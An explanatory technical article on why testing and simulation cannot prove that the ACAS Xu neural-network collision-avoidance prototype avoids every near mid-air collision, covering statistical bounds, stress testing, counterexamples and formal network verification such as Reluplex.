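# Why testing cannot prove that a neural-network controller avoids every collision

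## What is a learned collision-avoidance controller, and what would "no collision from any starting state" mean?

An airborne collision avoidance system is on-board equipment that tracks nearby traffic and, when another aircraft comes too close, tells the pilot or the autopilot how to manoeuvre. Airspace design and flight planning keep most aircraft apart, and air traffic controllers separate much of the rest. The on-board system is the last layer of protection and acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the *ownship* and the aircraft it has to avoid the *intruder*. The manoeuvre it commands, such as a strong left turn, is an *advisory*.

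Large airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which engineers wrote as a long list of if-then rules. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rules became hard to maintain because changing one can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore supported a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), whose logic comes from computer optimisation. The family includes ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, which advises climbs and descents, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, which also advises turns.

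The *controller* reads the state of an encounter and picks the advisory. A learned controller is a neural network whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from hand-written rules. The most closely studied learned controller grew out of an effort to make ACAS Xu smaller.

### How ACAS X arrives at an advisory

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the designers' own account, treats collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a standard model for sequences of decisions under uncertainty. The model has a set of states (here the positions and velocities of the two aircraft), a set of actions (the advisories), a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a penalty for each transition. A near collision carries a large penalty. Issuing an advisory, reversing its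 direction, and demanding a steeper climb or descent each carry a small one. Without these small penalties, nothing in the optimisation would discourage alerts in safe traffic, and crews who hear too many needless alerts stop trusting the system.

To solve the model the designers use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. They first divide the continuous range of states into a finite grid. At the final moment the cost of each grid state is plain: very high if the aircraft have collided, and low otherwise. One step earlier, the algorithm takes each state and each advisory, averages the costs of the states that could come next, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the advisory itself. The cheapest advisory is the best one for that state, and its cost becomes the cost of the state. The algorithm then moves back another step. Written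 out, the cost $Q$ of advisory $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ the probability of moving to state $s'$. The result is a table with one number for every pair of state and advisory. Kochenderfer and colleagues remark that the possible trajectories outnumber the particles in the universe, yet the backward pass took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, because it never lists the trajectories one by one.

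In flight, the system uses the table without doing any optimisation. Once a second, it takes new sensor measurements, estimates how probable each nearby state is, averages the table's numbers for each advisory using those probabilities as weights, and issues the advisory with the best average.

### From one table to 45 networks

The ACAS Xu table was hard to store. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a grid over seven variables with 120 million points. With one number for each of five advisories at every point, the table holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers had thinned out the original by a factor of 180. Certified avionics often cannot hold 2 GB, although modern hardware easily can. Because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, the researchers wanted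 a replacement for the table that would run on the old ones, and they thought anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

Julian and colleagues tried decision trees of up to 100 MB, but these still gave a different advisory from the table at over 6% of the grid points. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up only 2.4 MB and differed from the table at about 2% of the points. The work is known for this thousandfold compression. They trained the network only on the table, not on flights. Because a tiny numerical error can swap the best advisory for the second best, they penalised errors more heavily when they made such a swap more likely. The network preserved the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time with ordinary squared error, and 90–94% with the asymmetric penalty.

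The single network took fifty times as long to evaluate as the table, so Julian and colleagues split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Evaluation was then as fast as with the table.

The standardised ACAS X systems use lookup tables instead of these networks. Stroeve and Kroon (2025) state in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* that ACAS Xu, as published by the European and American standards bodies, stores its values in tables totalling 5 GB. The 45 networks are a research prototype, so a fault in them is not direct evidence about the equipment that aircraft carry.

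The prototype has nevertheless become the common test case for people who try to prove properties of neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to analyse it, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the fullest description of how the pieces fit together. Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 neurons (the small networks in Julian and colleagues' paper have 45 per layer). The neurons are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one adds up its inputs with fixed weights and a constant, then outputs the sum $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, that is, $\max(0, x)$.

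The controller as a whole takes seven inputs, with these ranges:

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | $\rho$ | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | $\theta$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | $\psi$ | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| Speed of the ownship | $v_{own}$ | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
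| Speed of the intruder | $v_{int}$ | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | $\tau$ | nine values from 0 to 100 s |
| Previous advisory | $a_{prev}$ | the five advisories |

The last two rows select one of the 45 networks (nine values of $\tau$ times five advisories). The selected network takes the other five numbers as input and outputs five scores, one per advisory, and the controller chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which leaves the course unchanged, a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second to the left or right, and a strong turn of 3 degrees per second to the left or right. If the two aircraft fly at the same altitude, $\tau$ is zero throughout and the controller uses only five of the networks.

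Such a network gives an output for every real-valued input, not only for the grid points of the table it imitates. Julian and colleagues count this as an advantage, with some reason. Between grid points, the table uses the value at the nearest one, while the network's output varies smoothly. They show two simulated encounters in which the network avoids a near collision that the table does not. But the network has been compared with the table only at the grid points, and not at the infinitely many states between them. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulating millions of states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

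### The claim that a proof would have to establish

Safety analysts define a *near mid-air collision*, or NMAC, as two aircraft being closer than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment. This lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point rather than model its shape. The definition is cautious, since an NMAC has less than a one-in-ten chance of being an actual collision, according to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues. Bak and Tran express the same idea in the controller's variables as $\rho$ below 500 ft and $\tau$ equal to zero.

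Let $I$ be the set of starting states, $U$ the set of NMAC states, and $T$ the horizon, meaning the length of time that the claim covers. Write $\varphi_{s_0}(t)$ for the state that an encounter has reached at time $t$ if it began in $s_0$ and the ownship followed the controller's advisories all along. The safety claim is then

$$\forall s_0 \in I,\;\; \forall t \in [0,T]:\quad \varphi_{s_0}(t) \notin U.$$

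In words: whichever starting state the encounter begins from, at no moment up to the horizon are the two aircraft in an NMAC.

The same claim has a form in terms of sets, which is the one that most verification tools use. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which takes an ACAS Xu model as its example, defines the reachable states at time $t$ as all the states that the system can be in at that moment after starting somewhere in $I$. Call this set $R_t$. The system is safe if $R_t$ and $U$ have no state in common at any $t$ up to the horizon. The set need not even be exact. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on systems that a neural network steers in discrete time steps, builds its safety condition on sets that contain the reachable states and may be larger. If the larger set misses $U$ at every step, the true one does too. (Its definition of safety also asks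 that the system arrive at a goal, which collision avoidance does not need.)

Two weaker claims are easily confused with "no collision from any starting state." The first is that the controller avoids a collision from *nearly every* starting state, so the states that lead to one make up a tiny share of $I$. The second is that collisions are rare *on average*, meaning that a random encounter in real traffic has a low probability of an NMAC. Regulators and designers mostly work with averages of this kind. They usually measure the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. They draw the encounters from an encounter model, a probability distribution fitted to recorded traffic.

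Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters, and their final set of networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 in 10,000, slightly better than the table's 1.472. If each encounter counts equally, that is about 1,451 NMACs. Suppose an analyst finds one more starting state from which the networks steer the ownship into an NMAC, and adds it to the sample. The count rises to 1,452 and the estimate to 1.452 in 10,000, so the networks still beat the table. The share of bad starting states doesn't change, because a single point in a continuous range has no size. Yet one such state is enough to make the "for every" statement false, however many other encounters succeed. In practice, nearby starting states are probably bad too, since a small change at the start usually makes a small change in the path, but the whole region can still be small enough for 10 million draws to miss.

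Whether a collision counts as a counterexample depends on what the claim assumes. The 1,451 NMACs refute the claim if it covers noisy sensors, which Julian and colleagues simulated. If the claim assumes correct measurements, an NMAC caused by a wrong measurement is not a counterexample.

### What the claim has to assume

The set $I$ must exclude states from which no controller could prevent an NMAC, or the claim would be false for every controller. The operating range contains such states: distances below 500 ft, where the aircraft are already in an NMAC, and some states slightly further out from which no manoeuvre would help. Bak and Tran therefore start every encounter more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the range, where the system always reports "clear of conflict". Every intruder then has to fly in through the boundary, which gives the controller its full chance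 to react. The speed limits come from the ranges on which Julian and his co-workers trained the networks. Outside those ranges, the scores have no connection to the table.

The horizon must be long enough for the aircraft to close the distance between them. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each close the ten nautical miles in about 25 seconds, which allows about 25 advisories. An ownship overtaking a slower aircraft by 100 ft/s needs ten minutes. A proof with a one-minute horizon would therefore cover the head-on case but not the overtaking one.

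The network outputs a turn rate, not a position, so the claim cannot be true or false until someone specifies how the aircraft moves in response to an advisory. Bak and Tran use a simple model in which an aircraft with speed $v$ and heading $\alpha$ moves according to $\dot{x} = v\cos\alpha$ and $\dot{y} = v\sin\alpha$. The speed stays constant, and the heading changes at exactly the commanded rate from the moment of the advisory until the next one a second later. They also check for NMACs only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s can cross the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC zone in less than half a second, so the model can miss a collision that happens between checks. Bak and Tran acknowledge this simplification and point to known methods for covering the time between checks.

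The claim cannot hold without some assumption about the intruder. If the ownship flies at 100 ft/s and the intruder's pilot may steer straight for it at 1,200 ft/s, no sequence of turns is certain to prevent an NMAC. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the sensors are perfect.

All of these assumptions favour the controller. A proof of safety that relies on them does not extend to real flights, where intruders turn, sensors err and pilots respond late. A collision under the same assumptions is harder to excuse since, as Bak and Tran put it, one would want the system to be safe at least under these conditions.

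### Open loop and closed loop

Much of the research on the prototype has addressed *open-loop properties* rather than the safety claim. An open-loop property is a statement about a network's output for a set of inputs at a single moment. In *Reluplex*, for example, Katz and colleagues checked that the network advises a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Such a property can cover infinitely many inputs, and proving it is a real achievement, but it involves only one evaluation of one network and doesn't cover how the aircraft move.

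*Closed-loop safety* means that no collision occurs over a whole encounter, as the controller and the aircraft act on each other. The advisory turns the ownship, which changes the distance and angles that go into a network one second later. This may be a different network, since the choice of network depends on the previous advisory. The cycle repeats up to the horizon. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety guarantee therefore has to include the dynamics of the system.

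A controller can satisfy an open-loop property and still cause a collision. One of the open-loop properties from the research on the prototype requires the controller to command a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. In a head-on encounter, a hypothetical controller could command a strong left turn for one second, a strong right turn for two, a strong left turn for two, and continue alternating in this way. It satisfies the property because it commands a turn every second, but the ownship never strays more than three degrees from its original heading and flies into the intruder.

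## How much can simulated encounters show?

Near-collisions are rare, and staging them with real aircraft is dangerous, so engineers test collision-avoidance systems mostly by simulation. They generate encounters, let the system steer through each one, and count the NMACs. How much the count shows about safety depends on which encounters they generate and how many.

### Building an encounter model from radar data

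The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes how analysts turn recorded traffic into an encounter model. They search radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other, extract the relevant variables, and fit a joint probability distribution to them. The distribution must be joint because the variables depend on one another. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, and a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce too many fast aircraft near the ground.

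The model often consists of two Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables influence others, with probabilities attached. One network generates the starting state of both aircraft. The other generates the changes from each moment to the next, so that the simulated aircraft turn, climb and accelerate much as the recorded ones did. Analysts based the models for ACAS X on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. If air traffic control is in contact with the aircraft, its instructions make their paths depend on each other, so the model generates the two paths jointly. For aircraft that fly by sight without coordination, it generates the paths independently and then combines them. There may be too few recorded tracks of new kinds of aircraft to fit a model, in which case analysts have to rely on expert judgement.

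An NMAC probability from such a simulation describes the system and the encounter model together. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce figures from the Federal Aviation Administration for one version of TCAS and one of ACAS Xa on three sets of encounters:

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS | NMACs per 10,000 with ACAS Xa | ACAS Xa relative to TCAS |
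|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 | 0.80 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 | 0.83 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 0.46 |

ACAS Xa has a hundred times as many NMACs per encounter on the last set as on the first, although the software is the same. It does better than the other system on every set, and the comparison between the two varies less from set to set. This is one reason designers prefer ratios to absolute probabilities.

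### Counting collisions

The basic method, Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw $N$ encounters at random from the model, simulate them all, and divide the number of NMACs, $K$, by $N$. Repeating this without the system gives the denominator of the risk ratio. Katz and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which TCAS cut the collision risk about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carried it, and about 62-fold when both carried it and followed its advisories. These reductions correspond to risk ratios of roughly 0.12 and 0.016.

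Chance alone makes $K$ vary by about $\sqrt{K}$ from one sample to the next. In the 10 million encounters that Julian and colleagues simulated, the final networks had about 21 fewer NMACs than the table, out of nearly 1,500. If these had been two separate samples, chance would typically have produced a difference of about 54, so a gap of 21 would not show that the networks were safer. Both systems flew the same set of encounters, which removes some of the noise, but it is safer to conclude that the networks are about as good as the table than that they are better. An earlier version of the 45 networks had about 1,846 NMACs, far more than chance could explain, and this result led the researchers to improve the training. Monte Carlo simulation is good at detecting a loss of average safety that large.

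### What follows from a test without collisions

Suppose a test of $N$ encounters produces no NMAC at all. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn encounter ends in one. If the draws are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

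If a test of $N$ simulated encounters produces no near mid-air collision (NMAC), the 95% upper confidence limit on $p$, the probability of an NMAC per encounter, is about $3/N$. If $p$ were any larger, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one NMAC. With $N$ = 1.5 million, the limit is 2 in a million. Supporting a claim of one in a billion requires about 3 billion encounters without an NMAC. If one NMAC occurs, the limit rises to about $4.7/N$, and the same claim requires about 4.7 billion encounters.

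The limit never reaches zero, however large $N$ becomes, and even $p = 0$ would not rule out a single bad starting state.

Conformal prediction, a more recent method, derives a guarantee from sampled runs by ranking them. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks that steer a simulated car past obstacles to a target. Each run's score is how far the car strays outside a series of obstacle-free boxes, plus how far from the target it finishes. A score of zero means the run was safe and reached the target. In each of three tasks, all 1,000 simulated runs scored zero.

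Because it is drawn in the same way, a new run is no more likely than any of the first 1,000 to have the worst score. The chance that it is the only one of the 1,001 to score above zero is therefore at most 1 in 1,001, and Xu and colleagues conclude with 99.9% confidence that a new run will be safe.

That percentage applies to the whole procedure of drawing a thousand runs and then one more, so it is not an upper limit on the failure rate of the particular controller that passed. For that controller, the same thousand runs give an upper limit of 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the $3/N$ rule. Both guarantees improve only in proportion to $N$, so conformal prediction would still need about a billion clean runs to reach one in a billion.

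The guarantee also applies only to new runs drawn from the same distribution as the test runs, though Xu and colleagues rightly point out that the method works without knowledge of that distribution. They drew starting states uniformly from a fixed region and disturbances independently at each step. When they enlarged the starting region by 10%, 20% and 30%, they simulated a thousand new runs each time because the old guarantee did not apply to the larger region. The guarantee does not cover a starting state that someone picks on purpose, and they acknowledge that the trained network has no formal guarantee of safe tracking.

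### Very low failure rates

Software engineers faced this arithmetic long before neural networks became controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) examined whether statistical testing could show that life-critical software meets its required failure rate, on the order of one in a billion per hour. By the $3/N$ rule, that takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand. They also considered extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults, and having several separately written versions of a program vote. If the versions fail independently, the probability that they fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli concluded that extrapolation still requires excessive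 testing, and that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Assume almost no prior knowledge, in the form of a flat prior over the failure rate $\lambda$, and suppose the system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The updated density of $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the probability of surviving a further time $t$ is

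$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For $t = t_0$ this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only an even chance of another thousand without failure, and nothing close to confidence in the next million. A stronger prior would give a higher probability, but most of the confidence would then come from the prior, which has to be justified by something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of the system's structure, and judged that even in combination these were not enough.

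A simulated encounter takes far less time than a real one, so running 3 billion of them is feasible. The difficulty is then the encounter model, which is based on a fixed number of recorded encounters no matter how many simulated ones an analyst draws from it. Nine months of radar tracks are not enough to determine whether some unusual combination of speeds and turns has a probability of one in a billion or one in ten million, and the simulation reproduces whatever the fitted distribution assumes.

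### Looking for rare failures on purpose

Plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on encounters that end safely. *Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution $q$, which favours dangerous encounters, and corrects for the bias afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of encounter $x$ under the encounter model, and $F$ is the set of encounters that end in an NMAC, the estimate is

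$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \in F]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If a certain kind of encounter makes up one in a million encounters in the model, but the analyst draws it one time in a hundred, each NMAC of that kind counts as one ten-thousandth of an NMAC. The estimate is correct on average, and a good choice of $q$ makes it precise with far fewer runs.

Choosing $q$ is the hard part, because the ideal distribution can't be constructed without already knowing the answer. It would draw only encounters that end in an NMAC, in proportion to their natural probability. The cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds. The analyst simulates a batch of encounters, picks out those that ended in an NMAC or came closest to one, refits $q$ to them, and repeats. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines the target as the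 member of a chosen family of distributions with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the ideal one. The survey lists aircraft collision avoidance among the method's uses.

Both methods estimate the average probability of an NMAC, as plain Monte Carlo does. They can also fail without any outward sign. The cross-entropy method refits $q$ to the failures and near-failures from earlier rounds, so it can concentrate on one kind of collision and stop drawing encounters that lead to another. The estimate then looks stable but is too low.

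*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way to fail instead of estimating the average. Lee and colleagues developed it while helping validate ACAS X. They received prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they could not see, so they controlled the simulation through its random number generator. For each encounter, they drew a starting state from LLCEM, a model of US traffic, and held it fixed. The search then chose the random seed for every simulated second, and the seeds determined how the pilots flew whenever they were not following an advisory.

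The search uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries sequences of choices and learns which earn the most reward. A path receives a bonus if it ends in an NMAC. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft, which guides the search toward collisions before it has found one. Each step also adds the logarithm of its probability to the reward. Because logarithms turn products into sums, these terms add up to the log-probability of the whole path, so the search favors likely failures over unlikely ones.

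Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated paths for each, and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before one pilot responded to the first advisory. By the time that pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was above. A search of 100 encounters among three aircraft found 25 NMACs, including some in which all three received the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this coordination fault and were working on it.

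Because the search steers every encounter towards an NMAC, the 18 in 100 is not a collision rate. The other 82 encounters can't be counted as safe either, because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, when the search finds no NMAC, either none is reachable from that starting state or the algorithm has missed it.

### Three hundred million runs of an unsafe controller

Measuring how well random testing finds collisions requires a controller already known to cause them. Bak and Tran had found collisions while trying to prove the prototype networks safe. They then checked whether random simulation would have found any.

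Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million encounters at a time, the number Julian and colleagues had used to test their single large network. They simulated perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight, to match the assumptions of the proof attempt. The aircraft began each encounter between 60,760 and 63,160 ft apart, with both angles and both speeds drawn uniformly from their full ranges. Bak and Tran repeated the batch a hundred times with the aircraft at the same altitude and a hundred times with the vertical separation changing. In the second setting, the time until loss of vertical separation, $\tau$, started between 25 and 160 seconds and counted down.

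In level flight, a batch produced 17.07 NMACs on average, or one in about 88,000 encounters, so practically every batch would include at least one. When vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million encounters, because an NMAC then requires both the right geometry and a $\tau$ that reaches zero just as the aircraft meet.

When events are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number of events per batch. Here $e^{-0.07} \approx 0.93$, so about 93 of every 100 teams that ran this test once, with 1.5 million encounters, would have seen no collision and reported a clean result for an unsafe controller. Their statistics would have been correct, because the true rate, about 5 in 100 million, is well below the 95% upper limit they would have calculated, 2 in a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing at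 least one NMAC, a team would need about 64 million encounters.

The collisions that sampling did find were also less varied than those from the proof attempt, which searched backwards from collision states. Nearly all of them involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. (Bak and Tran's text has this the wrong way round, but their averages for level flight are 133.4 ft/s for the ownship and 997.8 ft/s for the intruder.)

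| | Random sampling, 150 million runs per setting | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, level flight | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, vertical separation changing | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in an NMAC, level flight | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |

The 927.6 figure may be wrong, because Bak and Tran also give a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s for the intruder's speed, which is impossible for values that lie between 927.6 and 1,200 and average 997.8. The ownship speeds don't have this problem. With speeds drawn uniformly from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, about 43 million of the level-flight runs had an ownship faster than 881 ft/s, and none of them ended in an NMAC. An analyst with only those runs could have put the collision rate for fast ownships below 7 in 100 million, and might well have concluded that a fast enough ownship is safe,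 but the backward search found a collision at 881.6 ft/s.

### Could a fine enough grid close the gaps?

Random draws leave gaps, so it is natural to try a regular grid of starting states instead and to argue that nothing bad can happen between neighbouring points. Under the right conditions this is a proof. Let $m(s)$ be the smallest distance between the aircraft during the encounter that starts in $s$, minus 500 ft, so that a positive $m$ means no NMAC in level flight. Suppose $m$ cannot change faster than some known rate $L$:

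$$|m(s) - m(s')| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

If every starting state lies within a distance $r$ of some grid point, and $m$ exceeds $Lr$ at every grid point, then $m$ is positive at every starting state, so a finite number of simulations covers infinitely many states.

A fine grid needs many points. With $k$ values along each of $d$ dimensions, it has $k^d$ points, and halving the spacing multiplies that total by $2^d$. Julian and colleagues' table has 120 million points, but divided among the 45 networks, that allows only about 19 values for each of the five continuous variables.

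A grid for level flight would have to be much finer. An error of 5 ft/s in a speed grows to 800 ft over a 160-second encounter, which is more than the radius of the NMAC zone. With steps of 1 ft/s for the two speeds, a tenth of a degree for the two angles, and 100 ft for the starting distance across the same 2,400 ft band that Bak and Tran used, the grid has $1{,}100 \times 1{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 3{,}600 \times 24$ points, about 400 trillion. At a million encounters per second, simulating them all would take 13 years, and halving every step would raise that to more than 400 years. If the intruder can also turn, choosing one of five turn rates each second, a 25-second encounter has $5^{25}$ possible intruder paths, about 300,000 trillion, for every starting state.

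Faster computers would help with the number of simulations, but the smoothness assumption would still be false for this controller. The networks' scores vary continuously with the state, but the advisory is whichever one has the lowest score, and that changes abruptly. Suppose two starting states lie on opposite sides of the line where the lowest score switches from "strong left" to "strong right". After one second, the ownship's headings in the two encounters differ by six degrees. The previous advisory now differs too, so different networks choose the next one. If the ownship keeps turning the same way in each encounter, the headings are 60 degrees apart after ten seconds. Moving the starting states closer together does not shrink this difference, as long as they stay on opposite sides of the line. No finite $L$ can therefore be relied on, and safe results at the grid points do not guarantee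 safety at the states between them.

The angle to the intruder can also jump. It runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, the input jumps from one end of the range to the other although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran suspect that such a jump caused one of the collisions they reported, in which the advisory changed from weak left to strong right at that moment. In Julian and colleagues' final design, the scores also jump, because code outside the networks penalises "clear of conflict" if the previous advisory was a turn and straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 ft of each other.

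The smoothness argument holds within any group of starting states that receive the same advisories at every step, because the aircraft follow the same sequence of turns. But an encounter with 60 advisories has up to $5^{60}$ possible sequences. Most never occur, and simulating grid points cannot establish which ones do.

### The engineers' reply

Designers of collision-avoidance systems can fairly object that they never claimed a good risk ratio meant zero collisions. Lee and colleagues give three reasons why the risk cannot fall to zero: sensors are noisy, pilots take time to respond, and the system must not alert too often. The limit on alerts is a deliberate trade-off, because a more cautious ACAS X would prevent some of the collisions that Lee and colleagues found but would also issue more alerts in encounters that would have ended safely anyway. Bak and Tran accept the point too. They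 describe the output of such simulations as a risk score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and note that a faster intruder manoeuvring with hostile intent can clearly defeat the system.

The designers' own level-flight simulations illustrate how much the two standards differ. The prototype does very well by the designers' measure, the risk ratio, but it is also provably unsafe. If neither aircraft turned, two aircraft starting about 62,000 ft apart, with a random bearing, would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of passing within 500 ft of each other. Each batch would then include some 3,000 to 4,000 NMACs, allowing for fast passes that the once-a-second checks miss. With the networks in control there were 17, so the risk ratio is about half a percent, on this rough estimate and for this artificial mix of encounters.

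The average is the right measure for deciding whether to install a system, or which of two to install. A system that prevents nearly all collisions should not be rejected because it misses a few. But the risk ratio combines the NMACs a system fails to prevent with those it causes, and passengers and regulators may want to count these separately. Suppose 100 encounters would end in an NMAC without any system. One system resolves 95 of them and causes no new NMACs. Another resolves 99 but causes NMACs in four other encounters that would have ended safely. Both have a risk ratio of 0.05, because five NMACs occur with either system.

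Lee and colleagues built a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which one has an NMAC and the other does not. Across 2,700 starting states, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X had an NMAC that TCAS avoided, and 39 on which the reverse happened. They regard ACAS X as much safer overall and judged the cases in which it did worse than TCAS to be rare in operation.

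## Why is it not enough to verify the network's outputs?

Simulation tries one encounter at a time and leaves gaps between them. Neural-network verification leaves no gaps, but it answers a smaller question. An engineer picks a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of outputs that the network should never produce there. A program called a verifier then decides whether

$$\exists x \in X:\quad N(x) \in Y,$$

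where $N(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$. If such an input exists, it is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in $X$. To check that the controller never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close ahead, for instance, $X$ contains the states with an intruder close ahead, and $Y$ contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

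### Linear pieces

A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum along unchanged, or off, with an output of zero. Once it is settled which neurons are on, the network does nothing but multiply by constants and add, so its outputs are linear in its inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output. One neuron receives $x$, the other receives $-x$, and the output is the sum of the two:

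$$\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x) = |x|.$$

The graph has two straight pieces, one for each side of zero. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, which by its own equations is true only when $x$ is not negative.)

Within one on-off pattern, verification is a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Computers do this quickly. But each prototype network has 300 neurons, and each can be on or off, so there are up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Most of them never occur. In the tiny network, for example, the two neurons are never both on. The prototype networks have only five inputs, so the 50 neurons of the first layer can cut the input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can cut every piece into at most about 2.4 million smaller pieces, so at most roughly $10^{38}$ patterns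 can occur, which is still far too many linear programs to solve one by one.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$:

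$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its three entries is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network negates a variable $x$ by computing $1 - x$. It then adds up the results of all $n$ clauses, so its output can reach $n$ if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast verifier could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof also needs extra neurons to exclude values such as 0.5. These neurons compute $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ for a small $\epsilon$. The published condition requires this sum to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, which allows the middle values because the sum is zero there. Requiring the sum to equal $\epsilon$ leaves only 0 and 1, so the theorem still holds. However, the theorem is about the hardest ReLU networks to verify, and the 45 prototype networks could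 be much easier.

### Reluplex

The simplex algorithm, a classic method for solving linear programs, keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated limits one at a time. Katz and colleagues extended it to ReLUs in an algorithm called Reluplex. They represent each neuron by two variables, $b$ for its input sum and $f$ for its output. The weights give linear equations between the $f$ variables of one layer and the $b$ variables of the next, so the only nonlinear constraint is $f = \max(0, b)$. Reluplex lets the trial values violate this constraint temporarily and repairs it later, as simplex does with limits.

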